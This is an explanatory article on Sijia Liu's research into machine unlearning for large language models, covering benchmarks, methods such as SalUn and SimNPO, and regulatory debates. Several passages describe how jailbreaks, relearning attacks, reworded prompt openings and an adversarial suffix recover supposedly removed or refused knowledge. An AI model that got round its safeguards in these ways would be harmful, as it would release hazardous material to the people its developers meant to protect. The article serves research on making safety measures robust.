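# Sijia Liu on machine unlearning for large language models

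## What machine unlearning is and how Liu came to study it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen data, knowledge or abilities no longer affect what it does. Sijia Liu, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works on doing this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. In an example from *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the model Zephyr-7B-beta was asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975, and answered "Hina Ameen". Ameen is one of 200 fictional authors that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created with GPT-4 for *TOFU*, so that researchers could train a model on facts found nowhere else and then try to remove them. After unlearning, Zephyr's answer to the same question was that the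 author's name "is not mentioned", along with a stray non-word, "sierpina".

The name no longer appears in the answer, but it is harder to tell whether it has been removed from the model. The stray word suggests that the procedure did something other than delete one fact. A model whose training data had never included Hina Ameen would presumably have guessed a name, or replied in ordinary English that it had no answer.

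### Why developers want removal, and why they rarely retrain

Privacy law gave researchers their first reason to study machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering models trained on that data too, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call that reading very much up for debate in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Destroying a whole model because one person among thousands asks for erasure would be extreme, so researchers looked for a narrower remedy. Copyright gave them a second reason, as authors and newspapers sued OpenAI and Meta over training data.

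The third reason for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get round the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get output the model was trained to withhold. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model without the knowledge is inherently safer, because a successful jailbreak can't extract what the model doesn't know.

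Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data. Researchers judge methods that need less computation against this standard, because data that never entered training cannot have shaped the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state the standard formally in *Position*. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Let D be the training data and F the part to remove. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of models it produces equals the distribution that retraining on D without F would produce. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ. One popular way to measure the distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory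 of how much a computation reveals about any one record. It requires that, for every set of possible models, the probability that one procedure produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the other procedure, plus δ, and that the same holds with the procedures swapped. When ε and δ are near zero, an observer could hardly tell which procedure had produced the model.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to resemble a retrained one, using a fraction of the computation that retraining requires. Proofs that the resemblance is close exist mainly for small models, so developers of language models have to rely on tests.

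They accept this because retraining takes so much computing. Training Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, a figure that *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites to show why exact unlearning is impractical. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that the GDPR gives a company 30 days to fulfil an erasure request. Retraining Llama 2 70B within that deadline would occupy roughly 2,400 of those chips continuously, and another request the next month would mean retraining it again. Some schemes divide the training data into parts and save intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires only partial retraining, but according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) their overhead is prohibitive for large language models.

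Even a developer who could afford to retrain the model would first have to find the data to leave out. Liu and colleagues note that a model that can recite Harry Potter may have learned it from the novels or from online discussions of them, or may be drawing on search results it receives while answering.

### The problem and its four parts

Liu and colleagues ask how developers can efficiently and effectively eliminate the influence of specific "unlearning targets", and remove the abilities associated with them, while preserving performance on everything else. They examine this question in terms of targets, influence erasure, effectiveness and efficiency.

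The target of unlearning can be a set of documents or something looser, such as a concept. In a much-discussed 2023 experiment, Microsoft researchers chose Harry Potter and wanted the model to stop producing related content, regardless of where the model had learned it. The developer represents the target with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose. These examples need not come from the training data. A developer can extract them from the model itself or have them written for the purpose, so unlearning has to generalise from the examples to everything that resembles them.

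For influence erasure, Liu and colleagues want researchers to trace both the data behind an unwanted output and the model components that produce it, and to study the two together. Complete erasure should also withstand attempts to recover the removed material. They cite work in which others recovered supposedly forgotten material through jailbreaks or through relearning attacks, which briefly retrain an unlearned model on a small amount of related data.

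Effectiveness depends on what they call the unlearning scope, the boundary between the questions a model should no longer answer and those it should answer as before. Utility is how well the model still performs outside that scope. The hard cases lie near the boundary. One of their examples is a model that should forget economics but keep econometrics. Another example comes from Yoon and colleagues, who ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. No algorithm can answer that question, so someone has to decide what the request meant.

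Efficiency covers access to the model as well as computing time. Approximate methods take far less computation than retraining, but they still take a substantial amount for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Some people who want a model to forget something can only send it queries and have no access to its parameters.

Liu and colleagues then write down a commonly used objective, with the caution that it may be neither the only formulation nor the best:

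$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\left[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and unlearning means finding the θ that minimizes the whole sum. The loss ℓ measures how improbable a response to a prompt x is under the model, so a small loss means that the model is likely to give that response. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average. The first average, the forget loss, is taken over the forget set D_f, where y_f is the response the developer wants after unlearning, perhaps "I don't know". The second, the retain loss, is taken over the retain set D_r, which pairs prompts with their proper responses y to preserve the model's other abilities. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts.

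If λ is too small, the sum barely penalises collateral damage, and a model can achieve a very low forget loss by answering "I don't know" to every question. The danger is greater with gradient ascent, which specifies no y_f and only increases the loss on the original answers. That loss has no upper limit, so training can keep making those answers less probable long after the model has stopped producing sentences. Maini and colleagues found that methods that used a retain set outperformed those that did not. If λ is too large, the retain loss outweighs the forget loss. The original model already does well on the retain set, so the parameters barely change and the model can still answer questions about Hina Ameen.

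Finding a value in between can be difficult. Maini and colleagues tried one method that gives the two losses equal weight, and its results zigzagged during training. Utility fell sharply while forgetting improved, then slowly recovered as the forgetting wore off. Even methods with access to retain data could leave a model producing gibberish after two passes through the forget set, and one reply about an invented author's career plans ended in "running running running".

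### Data and abilities

Liu and colleagues use "unlearning" for both removing the influence of certain data and removing an ability, and the objective looks the same in both cases. They regard the two as intertwined, but consider data removal more important for intellectual property and ability removal more practical for safety. Either can succeed while the other fails.

Removing the influence of training data may not remove an ability, as Bogen and colleagues show with Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of him from the training data, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like him, because generative models combine what they have learned into things that weren't in their training data. Yoon and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model loses an ability but the data still influences it. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical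 solutions that it had no right to use, then makes the model fail on the questions in that collection. If the solutions improved the model's reasoning in general, and that improvement remains, they still influence the model.

For data deletion, a model retrained without the data at least provides a standard for success. Removing an ability has no such standard, because the ability's limits are a policy choice. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove with it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion measured against retraining and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Liu and colleagues' broader usage is workable so long as each claim comes with the right test, but the objection about measurement is a serious one. Without a reference model, a developer can show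 only that attempts to restore the ability have failed so far.

The three benchmarks that recur in this research fall on different sides of the divide.

- TOFU gives a model 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then requires it to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores a model on six criteria, among them verbatim recall, utility and the handling of repeated removal requests.
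- WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security with multiple-choice questions, 3,668 of them in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*.

TOFU directly compares unlearned models with retrained ones. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio of the probability the model assigns to several false answers to the probability it assigns to a reworded true one. They then test whether these ratios have the same distribution as those from a model trained without that author's data. A p-value above 0.05 would mean that the test found no significant difference between the two models. None of their four baseline methods exceeded 0.05, even when the model had to forget only two authors.

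MUSE also includes a retrained model, which Lee and colleagues use to check for a subtler failure, in which an unlearned model reveals that a text was in its training data. An outsider can often guess this from how well the model predicts the text. The prediction will be unusually good if the model has unlearned too little, and unusually bad if it has unlearned too much. In Liu and colleagues' examples, an unlearned model responds to MUSE prompts with rows of commas, which looks much like the result of too much unlearning.

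The aim of unlearning on WMDP is to make a model fail the benchmark's questions while keeping its scores on general tests, and there is no retrained model to compare it with. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the real hazards, because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the usual setup, with papers from the hazardous fields as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The score does not depend on whether the model was trained on those papers.

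### Liu's path to the subject

Liu came to unlearning from optimization, the mathematics of making a quantity as small or as large as possible. According to his curriculum vitae, he received a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Syracuse University in 2016, held a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan, and was on the research staff of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from 2018 to 2020. He remains an affiliated professor at the lab. His publications from that time often deal with zeroth-order optimization and adversarial robustness. Zeroth-order optimization improves a system by trying inputs and observing outputs, without the gradients (slopes) that ordinary training follows. Adversarial robustness is the study of models that must keep working when an attacker tampers with their inputs. The two subjects overlap in min-max problems, in which an attacker looks for the most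 damaging change and a defender trains the model to withstand it.

In January 2021 he moved to Michigan State, where he leads the OPTML (optimization and trustworthy machine learning) Group. The group first worked on unlearning in image models. In 2023 it found that removing many of a model's connections makes unlearning easier, and in 2024 it published SalUn, an unlearning method for both image classification and image generation. The same year it published an attack that made image generators produce unsafe pictures they had supposedly unlearned. Liu's interest in attacks carried over to language models, and the University of Florida (2025) announced a seminar where he would discuss using ideas from adversarial robustness to harden unlearned language models against relearning. In a set of slides titled *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Liu compares unlearning to surgery and to fixing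 "bugs" that shallow fixes cannot easily reach.

Liu's work turned to language models with *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey that also makes proposals for safety and governance. Liu and his co-authors, fourteen people from IBM, ByteDance and five universities, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 13 February 2024 and revised it five times by December. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in February 2025. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, one of the fourteen, also co-wrote Bogen and colleagues' critique.

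The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Cisco supported Liu's part in that paper. Later grants were explicitly for unlearning, and some came from AI safety programmes. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded a two-year grant to Liu, Shiyu Chang and Mingyi Hong for work on the theory and algorithms of language-model unlearning, which Hong's OptimAI Lab (2025) lists as technical AI safety research. Liu also leads a four-year NSF project with Stanford and Wayne State, and his funding for it is 268,000 dollars, according to Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025). Another grant, from Schmidt Sciences, is for work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes the aim as removing unsafe content from those steps as well as the answer, since a model can leave a dangerous fact out of its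 answer but still state it in the steps.

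## The case for unlearning as a safety and governance tool, and the objections

Developers usually make a chatbot safer through alignment training, which shapes its responses to fit human instructions and values. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare sample answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Liu and colleagues object that this is expensive, because people have to supply the judgements and the standard procedure has three stages that each take a lot of computation. They offer unlearning as an alternative that can work from bad examples, which a company can collect from user reports or its own testers' attempts to provoke harmful output, while good examples often require hiring people.

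The saving is smaller than it seems, because most methods still need a retain set and a bad example shows a model only what to avoid. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model asked how to get revenge on a friend suggests revealing the friend's secrets. After unlearning, it replies, "I cannot assist you with that topic," because the method in that example trains it towards a refusal chosen in advance. Stock refusals are easy to write, but alignment training teaches them too.

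Liu and colleagues wrote that developers could apply unlearning before, during or after alignment training. Research had concentrated on unlearning before alignment. They saw untapped opportunities in the other two options but did not describe how the steps would fit together. The order probably matters, since they also warned that later fine-tuning can negate unlearning. A developer who applies unlearning first has to check that alignment training hasn't brought the material back.

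A cheaper option is to leave the model's parameters alone and instead instruct it not to discuss a subject, or filter its inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a study in which prompting and filtering did about as well as fine-tuning, but they argue that such measures may not produce a "genuinely unlearned" model. They compare these measures to defences in image recognition that seemed strong because they hid the gradients attackers relied on, until later attacks broke them. The argument is most persuasive for models whose parameters anyone can download. As Bogen and colleagues point out, such a model has no enforced filters unless whoever runs it adds them.

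Liu contrasted unlearning with alignment more directly in a webinar that his *Talks & Workshops* page dates to December 2025. According to his slides, alignment shapes a model's responses, while unlearning aims to erase the influence of the data or knowledge behind them. Erased knowledge should also be hard to reverse engineer, which he calls "deep" forgetting. He added that alignment depends heavily on curated data as a proxy for human values and, citing a study from his own group, that poor data can teach a model misleading associations.

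### A test on models that read images

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They started with VLGuard, a safety dataset that pairs unsafe questions with refusals and safe questions with answers. More than 80% of the safe questions begin with "what", and only unsafe ones begin with "share". A model trained on this data could learn to refuse questions that start with "share" without learning much about harm.

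To find out, they reworded unsafe questions to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on refusals with two unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model away from its earlier behaviour on unsafe questions. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal response to unsafe material towards random values. Neither uses VLGuard's refusals as targets. They also trained another model from the start on image data after an automatic filter had removed unsafe examples.

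The table gives results on VLGuard for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. In the "What" column, an attack counts as successful if any of three rewordings drew an unsafe answer.

| Version of the model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after "What" | Harmless questions refused | Refused after "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Trained on filtered data | 65.7% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
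| Refusal training, mixed in | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Refusal training, added afterwards | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The models trained on refusals look almost perfect until the first word changes. Part of the jump comes from giving the attacker three tries, but with a single try the rate was still about 25% for those models, compared with 5 to 7% for the unlearned ones. Unlearning lowered accuracy on a standard test of ordinary picture questions by one to two percentage points. Its lead was narrower on a second safety dataset, SPA-VL. The unlearned models gave unsafe answers to about 18% of unsafe questions before any rewording, slightly worse than refusal training, and to 23 or 24% afterwards, compared with 33 to 38% for refusal training.

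This is good evidence that training on refusals can teach a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that the unlearned models had lost the harmful knowledge. Chen and colleagues used a model to classify responses to unsafe questions, and it labelled 94% of the RMU model's responses irrelevant and only 5% refusals. Its instructions were to label vague, badly written or nonsensical answers irrelevant, so garbled text counted as safe. Garbled text withholds the dangerous answer, but a model that produces it may still have the knowledge.

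The attacks were also fairly weak. One added a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) optimized to make the model comply. Refusal training failed against it 4 to 6% of the time and unlearning 2 to 4%, but Chen and colleagues computed the string on the original model, so it wasn't tailored to either defence. Researchers usually test for the deep forgetting that Liu asks for by retraining the model, whereas the attacks Chen and colleagues report only alter the prompt or the picture.

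The study also doesn't settle the 2024 claim about human feedback, because its baselines for unlearning are supervised. A similar trick, with "Please" as the opening word, worked on a model trained on preferences between answers, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare that model with an unlearned version. They tested models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and name larger ones as the next step.

### Removal as a regulator's remedy

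Regulators might also be able to order unlearning as a remedy. Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to destroy a model because the company had no right to use the data it was trained on. Liu and colleagues call the case of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, the most famous example. In a complaint filed on its behalf, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that WW and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without parental permission. The 2022 settlement required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay 1.5 million dollars. This was a new use of the remedy under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

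The case is a weaker precedent than the 2024 paper suggests. The paper describes the app's underlying model as containing the children's health information, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), nobody alleged that Kurbo had trained or used algorithms with the data. So the settlement shows that a regulator was willing to order the destruction of models, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a valuable model does contain illegal data.

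In that situation Liu and colleagues see unlearning as "a viable alternative to complete disgorgement". The company would remove the effect of the illegal data and keep the rest of the model. This seems proportionate when the data is a tiny share of the whole, but it wouldn't obviously have satisfied the WW settlement. The order covered models "developed in whole or in part" with the children's information, as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). A model that had unlearned the information would still have been developed partly with it. Disgorgement also stops companies from benefiting later from data they collected improperly, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, but an unlearned model might keep the general improvement from the data, as in Yoon and colleagues' example of the mathematical solutions.

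Liu and colleagues propose overseeing unlearning with an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card" that would record the parties involved, the data to be unlearned, the evaluation results and the details of the method. They also call for regulating unlearning, covering matters such as consent, data retention, transparency, accountability and verification. They consider this regulation particularly important in healthcare and security.

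These proposals take up a single paragraph and leave out most of what a regulator would need. The paper doesn't provide a template for the card or specify who would check it, what test result would count as forgetting, or what should happen if the removed material resurfaced. The card could also be hard to write, since it would have to describe the removed data, which might be someone's medical history, without disclosing it.

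Checking the card would be harder still. Liu and colleagues describe data forging, in which a company replaces batches of training data with others that yield nearly identical parameters. The company could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have erased records. Later work suggests that forged training may leave different errors from real training, but the question was still under study. An auditor could instead test whether a text had been in the training data, but the best methods have limited success on large language models. In December 2025 Liu still listed auditing and verification among the open problems.

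By late 2026 there was no clear public sign that any regulator had accepted approximate unlearning as compliance. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum convened technical researchers and data protection regulators from around the world. The researchers agreed that developers weren't yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on filters (Gray and Smith, 2025, *Technologist Roundtable*). *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) lists ways unlearning might help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, and the legal ambiguities and technical gaps that stand in the way. Ordinary deletion also raises unsettled questions. In a report on the right to erasure, the EU's data protection board, the EDPB (2026), suggested further guidance on when a company may refuse a request.

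### Knowledge with more than one use

Liu and his co-authors consider removing abilities the more practical kind of unlearning for safety. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) think unlearning works worst on abilities. They regard privacy as its most viable use because the target is a set of identifiable records. An ability has no such boundary, and the knowledge behind it often has both good and bad uses. For example, security professionals need the same details about software flaws that attackers do. Removing those details could also weaken the model's own safeguards, because it may then fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations.

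They also argue that a model can reconstruct removed knowledge from what it retains. It might derive a chemical synthesis from ordinary chemistry, or an attack on a computer system from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the whole curriculum.

Barez and colleagues argue this from principle and don't measure how often it happens. Still, the danger should grow as models get better at reasoning, because they can infer more from the harmless facts that remain.

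Liu and colleagues concede part of this in their 2024 paper. They say researchers often leave the scope of unlearning underspecified, and their list of unsolved problems includes precision, which means defining that scope well and preserving everything outside it. They also want tests with multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining several facts. Such tests could catch a model that reconstructs something it was supposed to have forgotten, but the developer would then have to remove one of the harmless facts it combined or accept the risk.

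The two papers share an author, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although his credited contribution to the later one was technical feedback and copy-editing help. The papers differ on whether the problem can be solved. Liu and colleagues expect progress from better benchmarks and new optimization techniques, while Barez and colleagues consider the limits inherent and want researchers to develop other ways of controlling abilities. The sceptics have the better argument about knowledge that is dangerous in some hands and useful in others, since a benchmark can't define a boundary that depends on who is asking. Their objection is weaker for narrow material with few legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues themselves say a developer might reasonably remove data such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus.

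### Clean models and unwanted outputs

Bogen and colleagues object more generally, as in their Spiderman example, that removing data doesn't guarantee what a model will produce, and that suppressing its outputs doesn't remove the data. They also give the real case of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had licensed their own photographs of him from places such as Disney World.

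*Safety Mirage* provides similar evidence. Chen and colleagues removed every example that their filter flagged as unsafe from the image training data, and the resulting model gave unsafe answers as often as the original. This isn't a clean test of removal, since the underlying language model had already learned from unfiltered text. But it does show that a developer can delete the obviously bad data without making the model safer.

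Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Suppose a company retrains a model without one person's records. A user who types in that person's address and demographic details may still get a correct guess about their health, because the model has learned from similar people. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxin could likewise ask the model to explain the difficult steps. Liu and colleagues list this sort of in-context extraction among the vulnerabilities that future methods should address, as part of what they call authenticity, meaning that unlearning holds up under varied and adversarial tests. It's hard to see how unlearning alone could address it, because the user provides the knowledge and the model contributes the general competence that its developer wanted to keep.

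Filters can help in such cases, though imperfectly, and sometimes the law may require nothing more. In a 2019 case about the right to be forgotten, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain results from users in the relevant countries but, according to Bogen and colleagues, not necessarily to delete the underlying information. A filter would be of little use to someone who objects that a company trained on their data without consent. Copyright infringement depends on whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work and whether the use is fair. Courts decide those questions case by case, so there is no formula for an unlearning method to apply. Liu and colleagues are right that a filter leaves the model unchanged, but whether that matters depends on which law the company is trying to obey.

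They hope that researchers will eventually certify unlearning in large language models, with guarantees like those for smaller models. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon. They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, and not to impose massive fines simply because some output still resembles the removed data. The Algorithm Card may be better suited to that standard than to a guarantee, since it would show a regulator what the developer tried and how it tested the result.

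## Two methods for making a model forget: SalUn and SimNPO

A developer filling in an Algorithm Card would have to report what else changed when the model forgot. Gradient ascent, which makes the answers in the forget set less probable, can change almost everything else in the model's behavior too.

The method minimizes log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with parameters (weights) θ assigns to answer y after prompt x. Halving that probability lowers the loss by about 0.69, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from one in a million to one in two million, so training keeps pushing the probability down even when the answer is already very unlikely. The model also uses these weights to produce grammar and recall unrelated facts, so the training damages those abilities too.

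In one comparison in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. It also reduced accuracy on retained data from 65.5% to zero, and on a set of school maths problems from 39.6% to zero. When ordinary training on retained data was added, accuracy on that data was still only 2.3%. A smaller learning rate would presumably do less harm, but the developer would then have to guess when to stop.

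### SalUn: changing only some of the weights

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, tried to contain the damage by leaving half of the model alone. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, is a method for image models. It starts by computing the gradient of the forget loss, which measures how quickly the loss on the forget set would change if each weight moved slightly. It then builds a mask that marks the weights with the largest gradients:

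$$m_S = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta; D_f)\big|_{\theta=\theta_o}\right| \ge t\right)$$

Here θ_o is the original weights and t is a threshold. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 for each weight whose gradient has an absolute value of at least t, and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues set t to the median, so half the weights could change. The unlearned model is θ_o + m_S ⊙ Δθ, where Δθ is the update from training and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication.

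SalUn usually updates the model using random labels. To make a classifier forget a photograph of an airplane, it labels the photograph as something else, such as a frog, and trains the model on that wrong label alongside correct examples from the retained data. It trains an image generator to respond to the unwanted prompt as though the user had asked for something else.

Fan and colleagues tested the classifier version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by removing a random tenth of the training images. Retraining took 43 minutes, and SalUn took less than three. They then compared each method with the retrained model on four measures: error on the forgotten images, accuracy on the remaining training images, accuracy on new images, and whether an outsider could tell which images had been in the training data. SalUn's average gap from the retrained model was 1.15 percentage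 points. The best of seven rival methods had a gap of 2.26 points, and gradient ascent had a gap of 4.12. Random labelling without the mask did worst, at 7.15 points, mostly because of its result on the last measure.

A model can succeed here and still recognise most of the forgotten images. The retrained model misclassified only about 5% of them, because it had learned from similar pictures.

When half the training images had to be forgotten, SalUn still had the smallest average gap, 2.65 points against 3.72 for the best rival. But its accuracy was 94.3% on the remaining training images, compared with 100% for the retrained model, and 89.3% on new images, compared with 91.7%. SalUn therefore lost utility despite its small average gap, and only one rival did worse on either measure.

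The results on image generation looked stronger. Fan and colleagues made Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, forget ten kinds of object one at a time, such as churches and golf balls. According to a classifier, the forgotten object was absent from 99.8% of SalUn's pictures, compared with 99.4% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 42.5% for Forget-Me-Not, two rival methods. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have cost too much, so they had no retrained model for comparison. They also tried to remove nudity. On a public collection of inappropriate prompts, SalUn produced the fewest nude images in every category they counted. Liu's group found in *To Generate or Not?* (2023) that unlearned image models could still produce unsafe images.

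### NPO and the trouble with its reference model

SalUn limits where a model changes. For language models, Liu's group worked on how hard training pushes on each example, starting from negative preference optimization (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced as a simple replacement for the gradient ascent loss. NPO adapts a form of alignment training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. It has no better answers and treats everything in the forget set as a worse one:

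$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model, π_ref, is the model before unlearning. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the setting β > 0 controls how quickly the pressure eases as the two models diverge. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

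$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

As an answer becomes less probable than it was in the reference model, w shrinks towards zero and training stops lowering the answer's probability. Gradient ascent keeps lowering it, because its weight is always 1.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), including three of NPO's four inventors, found a flaw in this scheme. At the start of unlearning, the model and its reference are identical, so w is 1 for every example and NPO behaves like gradient ascent while the model is still intact. Afterwards, w depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, which is a poor measure of how well the model still knows the answer.

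To test this, they trained a model on only half of a TOFU forget set, then applied NPO to both halves. They measured forget quality, which is TOFU's p-value for the comparison with a retrained model. A value near zero means the two models clearly differ. NPO scored 0.47 on the half the model had never learned and 0.00 on the half it had learned. Their own method, SimNPO, scored 0.70 on both.

SimNPO (simple NPO) drops the reference model and divides by the length of the answer, |y|, counted in tokens:

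$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin γ ≥ 0 can demand stronger forgetting, but Fan and colleagues got the best balance by setting it to zero. The gradient weight is then:

$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}$$

Suppose the forget set contains two ten-token answers and β = 2. The model gives the tokens of one answer an average probability of 0.9, using the geometric mean, and those of the other 0.3. NPO initially weights both at 1. In SimNPO's formula, π_θ(y|x)^(β/|y|) is the square of the average, so the weights are:

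$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{2(0.81)}{1.81}\approx 0.090 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{2(0.09)}{1.09}\approx 0.017$$

SimNPO therefore pushes about five times as hard on the answer that the model knows better. If both averages then drop to a third of their starting values, to 0.3 and 0.1, NPO still weights the two answers equally, whatever β is, because both averages have fallen in the same proportion. SimNPO's weights become 0.017 and 0.002. Their ratio matters more than their small size, because a developer can compensate for the size by giving the retain loss a smaller λ.

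Dividing by length also shifts unlearning effort towards short answers, on which NPO had done worse. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of a TOFU forget set and 0.81 on the longer half.

### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives results from Fan and colleagues. The TOFU columns cover forgetting ten authors, and the MUSE columns show how well the model answered questions about material it should have kept, on a scale of 0 to 100. RMU, which randomizes a model's internal responses, appears only for WMDP. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam.

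| Version of the model | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | MUSE news, kept | MUSE books, kept | WMDP biosecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 54.3 | 67.0 | 65% | 59% |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 53.8 | 74.5 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 37.6 | 23.7 | 26% | 44% |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 26% | 48% |
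| RMU | – | – | – | – | 32% | 57% |

On TOFU, NPO and SimNPO both pass the 0.05 threshold easily, and SimNPO's p-value of 0.99 against NPO's 0.79 is not much evidence that it is closer to retraining. With 20 authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.45 to NPO's 0.29, and its utility was 0.62, the same as the original model's. But the utility score combines several tests, and gains on some offset a loss on another. On questions about the invented authors that the model was supposed to remember, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54. The damage was mainly to the facts most like the forgotten ones, which Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey had identified as the hard cases.

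SimNPO's clearest advantage over NPO is on the Harry Potter books, where it preserved about twice as much of the material to be kept, though still far less than the retrained model. Compared with the retrained model, SimNPO also forgot too much, scoring zero on questions about the material to be removed. The retrained model scored 28.9, presumably because some answers can be worked out from other knowledge.

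Both methods brought WMDP accuracy down to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 11 points, while RMU lowered it by only two and left WMDP accuracy slightly higher. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's advantage to the fact that it changes only three layers, whereas they applied NPO and SimNPO to the whole model. So for removing hazardous knowledge, restricting which weights can change, as SalUn does, may matter more than using a better loss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that any method that works by driving a model away from its trained state will reduce its utility somewhat.

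*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of nine algorithms, also rated SimNPO and RMU as strong performers, but found that the rankings were quite sensitive. Researchers were still testing SimNPO in August 2026, in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*

### Gibberish and invented answers

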